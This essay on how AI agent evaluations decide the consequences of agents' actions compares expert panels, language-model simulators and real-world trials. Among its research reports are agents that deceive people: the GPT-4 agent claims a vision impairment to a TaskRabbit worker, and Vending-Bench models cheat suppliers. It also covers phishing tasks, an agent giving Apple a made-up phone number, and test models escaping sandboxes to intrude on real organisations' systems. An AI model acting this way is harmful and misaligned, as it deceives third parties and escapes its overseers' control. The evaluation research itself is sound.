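Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory distinguished games meant to discover or explore ideas from games that test a fixed capability. His laboratory uses loose, illustrative adjudication for the first kind. The second kind needs much more detailed rulings, and the laboratory rarely runs one. When someone wants firm numbers, it normally passes the work to specialists in modelling or experiments. Most AI evaluations that report a success rate are closer to tests. Expert rulings are well suited to evaluations that look for surprising strategies, or for the point at which agents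 tend to get stuck, because these are closer to explorations.

Sepinsky argues for worrying less about accurate rulings because the largest source of error in a wargame is the players. Even the real decision-makers might choose differently in a real crisis, so improving the model of combat does little to make the story as a whole more accurate. This argument doesn't carry over well to AI evaluation, because the agent in the sandbox is the system the evaluator wants to know about, rather than a stand-in for it. Unless the agent behaves differently because it is in a test, much more of the remaining error will come from the side that supplies the consequences.

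Experts could also do more to show that their odds are accurate. An evaluator could take a wholesaler's old credit applications, whose outcomes are known, remove the names, and ask the panel how likely the wholesaler was to accept each one. The set should include some decisions that surprised the wholesaler at the time. If the wholesaler accepted about three in ten of the applications that the panel rated at 30%, the panel's odds would deserve some trust. Nobody can run an equivalent check for a naval war. The wholesaler check would still leave some doubt about emails written by AI agents, which may be more polished than anything in the old files.

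### People between the agent and the world in 2023

Some early agent evaluations had a person adjudicate. In 2023 ARC Evals, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now the independent evaluator METR, tested whether agents had the skills to acquire resources and copy themselves. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues describe 48 runs in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, with four agents each attempting 12 tasks. A human overseer approved every action an agent took while browsing the web, but agents could sometimes take several routine steps elsewhere without approval.

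Each task came with written simulation instructions, which generally told the overseer to intercept any message to a real person and, for some tasks, to play that person. In the hardest of these, the agent had to obtain a university login by sending a deceptive email to a real student who had agreed to take part. The overseer would redirect the email to their own address and, in a process close to semi-rigid adjudication, decide how the student would respond, using the instructions as a guide.

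The run that the paper describes in detail never reached that decision. An agent built on GPT-4 researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck while signing up for web hosting. The grading instructions had already limited the run to partial success because the page was poor. In effect, the grade included a judgement about whether the page would have fooled the student, although no real or simulated student saw it.

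When a model refused to do something unethical, the overseers rewrote the refusal as a statement of intent to continue, because the study was about ability, not willingness. They did this ten times in the phishing run, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. They tried not to add anything that would help with the task. For most tasks they also supplied accounts on web services, since the agents often failed to create their own. This resembles a white card for the sign-up stage. It let the overseers see what an agent did next, but the agent's later successes didn't show that it could have signed up.

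Unstated rulings can occur even when a human is watching. In another run, an agent had to make sure its own program would restart after a failure. While testing its work, it mistakenly issued a command that would have shut that program down and ended the run. The agent kept running because its machine held only a simulated version of the program, and the real one was running elsewhere.

The best-known incident comes from an earlier round of this work, which OpenAI reported in the document it published with GPT-4. According to the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, the team prompted the agent to hire someone through TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. The team hadn't built a browsing tool yet, so a researcher carried out the agent's written commands, such as "click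 on Log in", and described each new page in text.

When the TaskRabbit worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, the agent replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker went on to solve the puzzle. Because the worker was a real person, nobody had to rule on whether a stranger would accept this excuse.

The researcher still affected what the agent could do. The researcher was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous. When the agent decided to give a CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which presumably would not have worked, the researcher replaced that thought with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the agent went back to ask for help. The researcher's involvement probably also hurt the agent. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the agent was ready to submit the final answer, plausibly because relaying every click through a person caused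 a delay that working software might have avoided.

The team gave the hint to explore abilities just beyond the reach of the models it had, and it stopped giving such help in the 12-task study. Kick recommends similar help for training. If the defenders miss a scan of their network, an observer can teach them to read the logs, and the red team can scan again later. But a coached success is weak evidence of what someone can do alone, so evaluators have to report the coaching alongside the result.

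### What the experts cost

The time experts spend on panels adds up quickly. Suppose an evaluator runs the shop test a hundred times and each run needs only six decisions, one for each outside party. If a panel of five spends six minutes on each decision, the test takes 300 hours of expert time. A realistic run would need many more decisions, since suppliers haggle and customers arrive every day.

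Cyber exercises also require many people and months of planning. Locked Shields involved about 250 people in 2013, of whom only 140 were there to be trained. Kick allows six to twelve months to plan a full live exercise that lasts one or two weeks. A tabletop discussion takes one or two months to plan and at most three days to hold, but it includes no live attacks.

Staffing a cyber range for AI agents would be harder still. To cover GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy one after another, a human security team would have to work around the clock for more than a week. The team would also know that an attack was under way, unlike an analyst at a real company.

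Slow rulings do less harm in tasks that can be paused. The evaluator can stop the shop's clock while the panel discusses the supplier, and the agent need not notice. A live website or network keeps running during the discussion, as the expired CAPTCHA showed, so a slow ruling there changes the task itself.

Inconsistency is probably the most awkward problem with expert rulings, because evaluators want to compare this month's agent with one from last year. In the meantime, the credit managers may have left or read about a wave of fraud. Even within a day they get tired, which Pellegrino mentions as a risk of long adjudication sessions. Their biases are a further problem. An evaluator can measure some of the inconsistency by putting a few old emails back into the pile and checking how often the ruling changes, but this takes even more expert time.

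Using the experts before the test would be cheaper. They could set odds for a few hundred varied emails, and a cheaper adjudicator could use those as precedents. This would keep some of the experts' knowledge and make later rulings more consistent. But part of the original problem would return, because somebody would have to decide which precedent applies to a new email, such as an agent's offer to translate a catalogue.

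Exercise organisers still use people on a large scale. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) reached version 3.1 in March, and CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) reports that 41 nations took part that year and that the exercise now included "AI-driven narratives". In many recent AI evaluations, including Vending-Bench and AISI's cyber ranges, people instead work mostly before and after the run. They build the networks, write the formulas and read the logs, but don't answer the agent's emails or respond to its attacks.

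## The view that a language model can simulate the outside world

A language model can answer an agent's emails during a run when no person does. One argument for this is that it saves time. The panel of five credit experts needed 300 hours to make six decisions in each of a hundred runs. A language model can write those 600 replies in an afternoon, so the evaluator can let suppliers haggle and customers complain as often as they would in a real shop.

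An LLM simulator can also stand in for a system that nobody has built. To test how an agent would run a city's traffic lights, the evaluator describes the controls in a page of text and lets the model simulate the traffic. Unlike a table or a copied blockchain, a language model can play people, so it can respond to an offer that no rule covers, such as an offer to translate the wholesaler's catalogue.

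### From a description to a reply

Suppose the shop's agent has a tool for ordering lamps from the wholesaler, but no working program runs it. The evaluator describes what the tool does, what information it needs from the agent, what it returns and which errors can occur. The evaluator also writes a hidden state, which is a set of facts the agent can't see. In this example, those facts are that the wholesaler has 60 lamps in stock and won't sell fewer than ten at a time.

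When the agent orders 40 lamps, the testing software intercepts the order and sends the simulator a prompt containing the tool description, earlier calls and replies, the hidden state and the new order. The simulator then writes what the ordering system would have returned, such as a confirmation with a delivery date, and the agent sees only this reply.

The hidden state has to change too. The wholesaler now has 20 lamps, an order to pack and an unpaid invoice. In a careful set-up, the simulator lists these changes and an ordinary program records them before the next call. In a looser one, nothing stores the state, and the simulator has to work out from the history how many lamps are left.

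To simulate a person, the evaluator replaces the tool description with a character and some private aims. For example, the wholesaler's owner might want new customers but have lost money on a new customer last month.

### Finding failures with invented tools

In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, which established this approach in AI safety testing. They wanted to find harmful mistakes by agents with access to things like email and bank accounts. Before that, testers had to build a working imitation of the bank, set up fake accounts and read through the logs. In ToolEmu, GPT-4 simulated the tools from their descriptions and graded the finished runs.

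Of the 36 groups of tools in the test set, only 6 resembled tools that already had a sandbox. 23 resembled services such as Gmail, which had public interfaces but no sandboxed tests, and 7, including traffic control and emergency dispatch, had no public interface. In each of the 144 test cases, a well-meaning user left out something important. For example, one user asked the agent to delete some files to free up disk space without saying which files it must keep.

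Dangerous situations are rare, so an ordinary simulator seldom produces one. Ruan and colleagues therefore added an adversarial simulator, which also receives a description of the possible harm and arranges the hidden state to bring it about. If the risk were paying the wrong supplier, it might put two suppliers with nearly the same name in the agent's address book. After human checking, the adversarial simulator exposed true failures in 50.0% of test cases, compared with 39.6% for the ordinary one.

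For that check, annotators examined the failures that the automatic grader had reported and judged whether the simulated events could have happened with real tools and whether the agent's action was truly risky. With the ordinary simulator, 72.5% of the reported failures met both conditions, and with the adversarial one, 68.8% did. In a separate check, annotators found 91.9% of the ordinary simulations and 85.6% of the adversarial ones realistic. The team also took seven failures by an agent using a command line and tried to recreate them on a real virtual machine, where six happened again. Recreating them took 8 hours, compared with 15 minutes in simulation.

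This is good evidence that a simulator can find real faults quickly, which is what Ruan and colleagues built theirs to do. They presented it as an aid to human testers, not a replacement. This is weaker evidence that a simulator can support a capability estimate. The annotators judged whether events were possible, and a possible outcome may be unlikely, as with wargame rulings. The 72.5% and 68.8% also cover only failures that the automatic grader reported, so they don't measure how many the simulator hid, perhaps by letting a destructive command pass without doing any damage. An evaluator can also run a command line for real in a sandbox anyway, and nobody recreated the failures that involved a bank.

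### Playing users and umpires

In ToolEmu, the user gave the agent one instruction and said nothing more. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) let the user keep talking with the agent. GPT-4o played both the user and the tools, with different information in each role. The simulated user couldn't see the agent's tools or what they returned, and the agent couldn't see the user's aims. The tool simulator also received instructions written for each scenario, which made its replies easier to control and reproduce.

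The team ran 1,840 conversations in 92 scenarios, with four models as agents, and found safety risks in more than half. Some simulated users had harmful aims and worked up to them gradually. One wanted advice on coaching people to invent asylum claims, and began by suggesting that understanding invented claims would help genuine applicants. A script can't adjust its next message to the agent's last answer. The simulated users scored an average of 9.1 out of 10 for believability, but a believable user may still do something that real users seldom do.

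A language model might also replace the skilled umpires that free adjudication needs. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using language models in wargames. Matrix games seem especially suitable because the action, the arguments for and against it, and the ruling are all text. A model could read the arguments and give a percentage, and a program could then draw the random number, as with the credit panel. A wargamer could then play the same game hundreds of times. Bias would still be a problem, because language models have biases of their own.

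### Correct replies, wrong records

A simulator can correctly confirm the order for 40 lamps and still get the stock level wrong. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had an agent use small working programs, such as a system for managing investment funds, and recorded the reply to each tool call and the state before and after it. The benchmark contains 400 of these calls from 167 environments.

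Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then had to predict what the program had done. Each model received the complete state before the call, the call and the tool's code. It wrote a reply and a list of changes to the state. A script applied the changes and compared the result with the true state. The reply and the state each had to match exactly. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

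| Correct number of changes to the state | Samples | Replies exactly right | States exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the call fails) | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
| None (the call succeeds) | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

The models almost always left the state alone when nothing should have changed. They got the whole new state right in 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 23% (Qwen3.5) of cases where something should have changed. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% with a single change, and no model exceeded 4% with five. Accuracy partly recovered beyond six changes, mostly on repetitive updates such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

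The lowest reply scores are less serious than they look because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote the right message but left out the formatting around it, which counted as a mismatch.

A wrong state is more worrying when the reply is correct, because the agent sees no sign of the error. Liu and colleagues report that, for four of the models, 50–64% of wrong states in cases needing three or more changes came with a correct reply. Their breakdown by number of changes implies a higher share, above 60% for all four models and 90% for GLM-5 at five changes.

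In the shop, the wholesaler's system would confirm the order for 40 lamps, but its stock would stay at 60. Two weeks later the agent might order 40 more, and the simulator would confirm those too, even though only 20 should be left. The evaluation would then credit the agent with sales of lamps that the wholesaler never had.

Other errors would produce false fails. In one sample, the call added three wildlife sightings with valid coordinates and times, and the program accepted them. Three models rejected them as having invalid latitudes, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. In another sample, DeepSeek-V3.2's reply described a task as already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress.

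Exact matching somewhat understates the models' accuracy. When a call checked a one-time password, Qwen3.5 identified all five things that should change but wrote a time 34 seconds off from the one the program recorded. No model could have read the program's clock, and the error would matter in few evaluations. But values that existed only at run time appeared in just 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures.

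Some of the groups are also very small, with only four to six samples for certain numbers of changes in the 7–12 range. Liu and colleagues later built a larger set, with 100 samples for each number of changes from zero to twelve, and found a similar decline. The models got 53–81% of states right with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five.

The main results come from models answering without step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. An appendix repeats the test with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% of state changes, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7% and the best score rose only to 24.7%. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

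### Giving the simulator the state and the code

The seven models had the current state and the tool's code when they made the errors above, so supplying both doesn't prevent every error. Supporters of simulation can still reply that many errors come from making the model remember too much. If the prompt contains the state and the code at every step, as Liu and colleagues recommend, the simulator doesn't have to reconstruct the stock from old emails, which should keep it from forgetting an earlier order.

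A live simulation would also be harder than the benchmark in one respect. Every sample in EnvSimBench starts from the true state, even if the model got the previous one wrong. In a running shop, the next order would start from whatever the simulator had recorded, including its mistakes.

Training helps a little. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on recorded tool calls, and it got the state right in 45.3% of all samples, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but in only 2% of samples with five changes. They also used it in place of much larger models in a system that builds test environments. The number of environments that passed the quality check rose from 191 to 204, at less than a tenth of the cost, though they acknowledge that the check overlapped with the training data.

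An evaluator who has the tool's code can usually run it and get the right answer every time. The simulator is most useful where no code exists, as when the owner decides whether to trust a new customer. So it makes sense for a program to track the stock, invoices and bank balance, and for the language model to write only the owner's side of the conversation. Vending-Bench divides the work roughly this way.

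A simulated person with a narrow job can be quite reliable. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), agents may ask a simulated user for help while working on a task. Reviewers checked 312 of the user's replies for whether a human with the same information would have responded similarly, and judged only 4 to be wrong. That user mostly had to pass on facts it had been given, whereas the wholesaler's owner has to make a decision.

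### Simulated customers and real ones

Until recently, few researchers had checked whether real people behave like the simulated ones used to test agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons. Xuhui Zhou, who led the work on HAICOSYSTEM, helped to run it. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and retail customers played by a language model. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent and the tasks the same.

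The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with some. The simulated customers were easier to serve and tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, whereas a person might write only that they wanted to return something. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. More capable models did not reliably behave more like people.

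However, these people were playing customers. Each had instructions to book a flight or return a purchase, so none could change their mind as real customers can. For an online shop, whether customers change their minds may matter more than how they write.

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied customers who were spending their own money. A Chinese matchmaking service had used an AI sales agent in 2,790 conversations, of which 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

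The simulated messages were on average 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points too keen for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of these messages and weighed up the offer in 21.9%, while simulated ones resisted in 13.5% and weighed it up in 40.1%. The simulator didn't invent purchases, so an evaluator who counted only sales might miss the problem. But a shop agent tested on such customers would seem better at keeping people interested than it is, and would get little practice with people who want to be left alone.

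Simulated customers can make an agent look either worse or better than it does with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They grouped the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

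Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be a statistical effect. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "never" group were probably easier than they looked. The same effect can't easily explain the drop on the middling tasks. Among the American participants, the simulation also matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely than speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded in 39.4% of tasks with the first group and 50.6% with the second.

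Newer simulators can even push back more often than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in each case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded differently to challenges and endorsements, much as real users did, but it pushed back far too often, after 50% of challenges.

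GPT-6 Luna mostly objected to statements that seemed wrong, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A simulated wholesaler with this habit might refuse credit because the agent's email misstated a tax rule, an error that a busy owner would never have noticed. Language models judged both the pushback and the correctness of the statements in this study, with no new human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

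The studies used different models and situations, so it's hard to say how much of the change in direction comes from newer models and how much from simulating arguments about beliefs instead of purchase returns. The evidence on customer service and sales mostly suggests that simulated people are too easy to deal with. An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting 14 points from every score, because the error depends on the simulator, the task and the customer.

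Whether a simulation is accurate enough also depends on whether the evaluator needs to predict individuals or groups. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used records of 31,865 online shopping sessions and found that prompted models predicted only 11.86% of shoppers' actions, though a person might also struggle to predict a stranger's next click. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), groups of simulated people reproduced how cooperation developed in human groups, although the individuals behaved differently from real ones. Simulated shoppers might therefore estimate total sales reasonably well but still be a poor test of how the agent handles one angry customer.

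### Making simulated people more lifelike

Changing the simulator's instructions is the easiest remedy, but results have been mixed. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Chen told the simulator that it was allowed to be bored or impatient, which greatly reduced the average error, mainly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant. Huang had more success telling the simulator to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. With this instruction, GPT-6 Luna distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as real users did, but it still disputed challenges that seemed wrong.

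Others have tried giving simulators more varied characters. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that an ordinary simulator running on DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.17 for human-likeness, compared with 0.93 for people. An initial set of generated characters raised the simulator's score to 0.47.

Researchers can also train a model on what real people did. The shopping study found that even simple training of this kind greatly improved the predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on the users' side of real conversations and found that AI assistants performed substantially worse with these simulated users. Earlier simulators may have made the assistants look better than they were, but the trained ones may also be harder to work with than real people. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained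 to imitate people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real people, which they attributed to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role.

The evaluator could also have a language model estimate the chance of acceptance for hundreds of the wholesaler's old credit applications, at far less cost than a panel, and compare its estimates with the wholesaler's decisions. The evaluator should check the refused applicants separately, because in Chen's data the simulator was almost exactly right about the people who said yes, and an average over everyone would have hidden much of its error about those who said no.

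## The view that the agent should be tested on the real world

Checking a simulator means comparing it with real people, so supporters of real-world testing argue that the evaluator should use real people from the start. The shop's agent could email a real wholesaler and wait for its answer. If the wholesaler grants thirty days' credit, nobody has to decide what a wholesaler would have done. The agent that hired a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 got its answer from a real person.

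A real wholesaler can also do things the evaluator never considered. It might call the shop, look up its address on a map, or ask a competitor whether anyone has heard of it. An evaluator who didn't think of phone calls won't have given the agent a telephone, and using a panel or simulator won't reveal the omission.

### From supervised tests to open-world evaluations

Early testers worried that an agent on the open internet would do something nobody could undo. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) proposed an automatic safeguard. Kinniment and colleagues had relied on a human overseer, but Naihin and colleagues wanted tests that could run whenever someone changed the agent's code, which is too often for a person to watch. Before the agent takes any action that would access the internet or the computer's files, a second language model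 scores the action for safety from 0 to 100, and a low score halts the test.

They tried this monitor on records of AutoGPT, an early agent, attempting 29 tasks such as finding information on a web page or fixing a typo in a program. They checked 100 outputs by hand and found none unsafe, so they wrote 57 bad outputs and replaced 30% of the records with them. The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 9% of the acceptable outputs. If only one output in a hundred were bad, as seems more likely in ordinary use, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

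False alarms matter because a blocked action has no real consequence to observe. If the monitor wrongly stops an email to a wholesaler, the evaluator again has to guess the reply.

By 2026 researchers were giving agents real tasks that lasted days or weeks. That year Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed ten such projects in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* and argued for more of them because benchmark scores can mislead. A benchmark task needs a precise specification and automatic scoring, but developers can train a model on any task that has both, so scores may rise faster than the model's usefulness. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, for instance when a CAPTCHA stops an agent that could have done the rest of the task.

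Kapoor and colleagues would instead run one or a few long tasks, let a person clear incidental obstacles, and study the logs closely. What is barely possible today may soon be common, so they want to know the best an agent can do with enough money and support. An average over hundreds of short tasks doesn't show this.

They define open-world evaluations by five loose criteria: a real setting, a long task, few tasks, human help when the agent gets stuck, and judgement based mainly on logs. A test needn't meet all five. Their examples include a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler inside a sandbox. That project didn't need any outsider's agreement, so it has little bearing on who should decide how outsiders respond. Their own first trial is much more relevant to that question.

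### Getting an app past Apple

The team asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the forms, the privacy policy and Apple's reviewers, whom the agent couldn't control. In 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the policy, filled out the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

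Building and submitting the app cost about $25. The total cost was about $1,000, mostly because the agent kept checking whether Apple had made a decision on the app, at first every five minutes.

People stepped in five times. Four interventions dealt with Apple's requirements or faults in the team's set-up, and the other came after the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also gave Apple a made-up phone number, possibly because the team had told it that this was a test. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch didn't work and one of the screenshots in its listing had visible formatting errors.

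This case shows what a real trial can add. Someone designing a simulated reviewer might well have made it reject a fictional phone number, which would have produced a false fail. But Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the team didn't learn how the agent would have responded to one. A simulated reviewer could have tested that by rejecting every agent's first submission.

### A simulated shop and a real one

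Vending-Bench has a real-world counterpart in Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that created the benchmark, worked with Anthropic on the project.

In the current version of the simulation, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. This version adds late or failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

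Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September results averaged over six runs per model. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

All three newly tested models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real supplier might stop delivering or call in a debt collector, so the value of these tricks presumably depends on how strongly the simulated suppliers retaliate.

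The real shop opened in 2025 with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. The shop lost money, and according to Anthropic, the steepest loss came when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Even this shop was partly simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler, as a white cell would in a wargame. The customers were real, but the test couldn't show whether a real wholesaler would have trusted the agent.

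Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could see what it had paid for each item and use a web browser to compare suppliers. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and a third to design merchandise, and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The chief executive agent probably helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

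Futurism reports that a version of the shop at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism contrasts this with the later success of Claude Opus 4.6 in the simulation, but the two runs differed in model as well as setting.

### What the real customers did

The original Vending-Bench simulated customers with a sales formula, so the agent received no requests from them. In the real-world test, Anthropic's staff asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which led to more requests for heavy metal objects. They also persuaded the agent to give out discount codes and then to apply those discounts to other people's purchases. When one of them asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff, the agent announced a plan to end discounts but was offering them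 again within days.

Some of the surprises were opportunities. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Another customer suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, and the agent set up a service to do this.

In the second phase, customers targeted how the business was run. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the shopkeeper and its chief executive were keen until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, a member of staff claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. The agent believed this and eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

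Probably no one would have thought to write the onion contract into a simulation beforehand. An LLM simulator might have produced something like it, but an evaluator would have had no way to know whether real customers try such things. Running a real shop showed that they do, at least when they work at an AI company and like trying to trick its products.

### Why the pair is not a controlled comparison

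Subtracting the real shop's results from the simulated ones does not isolate simulation error, because the two setups differ in too many other ways.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Newest tested in September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 |
| Repetitions | Five or six simulated years per model | A continuing business whose owners kept changing the set-up |
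| Customers | Simulated | Mostly Anthropic staff, some of them trying to trick the agent |
| Suppliers | Simulated, some of them hostile | In the first phase, Andon Labs |
| Human help | None during the run | Restocking, checking purchases and undoing mistakes |
| Main result | Final bank balance | Profit or loss over time |

The two projects also influenced each other. Epoch AI notes that the second version of the simulation builds on lessons from real deployments, so any closer resemblance between its results and a real shop's is partly deliberate.

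Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than the human in the first Vending-Bench, while its successor lost money in a real office. This fits the evidence from customer service and sales that simulated people are too easy to deal with. But the office staff were probably harder on the agent than ordinary shoppers would be, so a simulation that matched the staff exactly might underestimate how well the agent would do in a railway station.

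### People who never agreed to a test

Anthropic's staff knew that an AI system ran their shop, and Anthropic bore most of the damage. Other real-world tests affect people who haven't agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues mention the AI Village, a project that gives agents their own computers and goals such as raising money for charity, where agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues' own trial took up Apple's reviewers' time, and they told Apple about it only once they had a result. One breathing app does little harm, but a laboratory that ran this test a hundred times on every new model would add to the spam the team warned about.

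A sandbox doesn't remove this risk completely. In July 2026 models under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21.

Anthropic responded with a large review of records from its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments that other companies had supplied. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

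Checking the logs after a test can reveal an intrusion but can't prevent it. After missing the made-up phone number until they later checked the logs, Kapoor and colleagues decided to monitor agents' actions during future tests. A second agent could do some of the monitoring, much as Naihin and colleagues proposed in 2023. Sandboxed tests need such monitoring too, since an evaluator who believes that nothing can get out of the sandbox has little reason to check whether anything does.

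The evaluator can also ask for consent. A wholesaler might agree to receive a few requests from AI agents over the next six months, mixed in with its ordinary mail, without knowing which they are. The wholesaler would be a little more suspicious than usual, but it would still be deciding about its own stock and money. This won't work for testing whether an agent can deceive strangers into harming themselves, and evaluators should probably leave that to role players.

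### One run, with help, in a changing world

An agent that succeeds only one time in five may still succeed on its first attempt. The App Store trial shows that the agent could publish an app, which is enough to justify warning Apple, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Repeating the trial a hundred times would have cost about $100,000 at the original price, though much less with fewer status checks. A single attempt at the C compiler cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable for comparing the accuracy of agents, because luck may affect the results more than the difference between the agents does.

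Simulated runs vary as well. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 ± $1,181. Five simulated years per model were too few to separate them, but an evaluator can simulate more.

Help from people is harder to deal with. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately allow it and count each intervention. In Project Vend, much of the help came from bystanders. A customer stopped the onion contract. Another pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire a security guard, and the $10 an hour it proposed was below California's minimum wage. The project's overseers had to take the business back from the supposed new chief executive. Real shopkeepers get advice from customers too, so removing all of it would make the test less realistic. But anyone who looked only at the profits would give the agent credit for avoiding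 an illegal contract that it had been ready to sign.

Some of the shop's improvement may also have come from the customers. Anthropic says it helped that staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. A newer model that took over the shop then would have looked better than its predecessor even if it were no more careful. Other real settings also change in ways that make models hard to compare. Worked solutions accumulate on the internet, and there is some evidence that App Store reviews already take longer because so many people now build apps with AI.

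### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A natural compromise is to run a few real trials, measure the simulator's error on them, and use that error to correct the results of many simulated trials.

Suppose the agent emails 40 credit requests to wholesalers who have agreed to take part, and the evaluator gives the same 40 requests to an LLM simulator. The wholesalers accept 12 and the simulator accepts 20, so the simulator's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points too high. The agent then writes 1,000 more requests of the same kind, and the simulator accepts 55% of them. The evaluator subtracts 20 points and estimates that real wholesalers would accept 35%.

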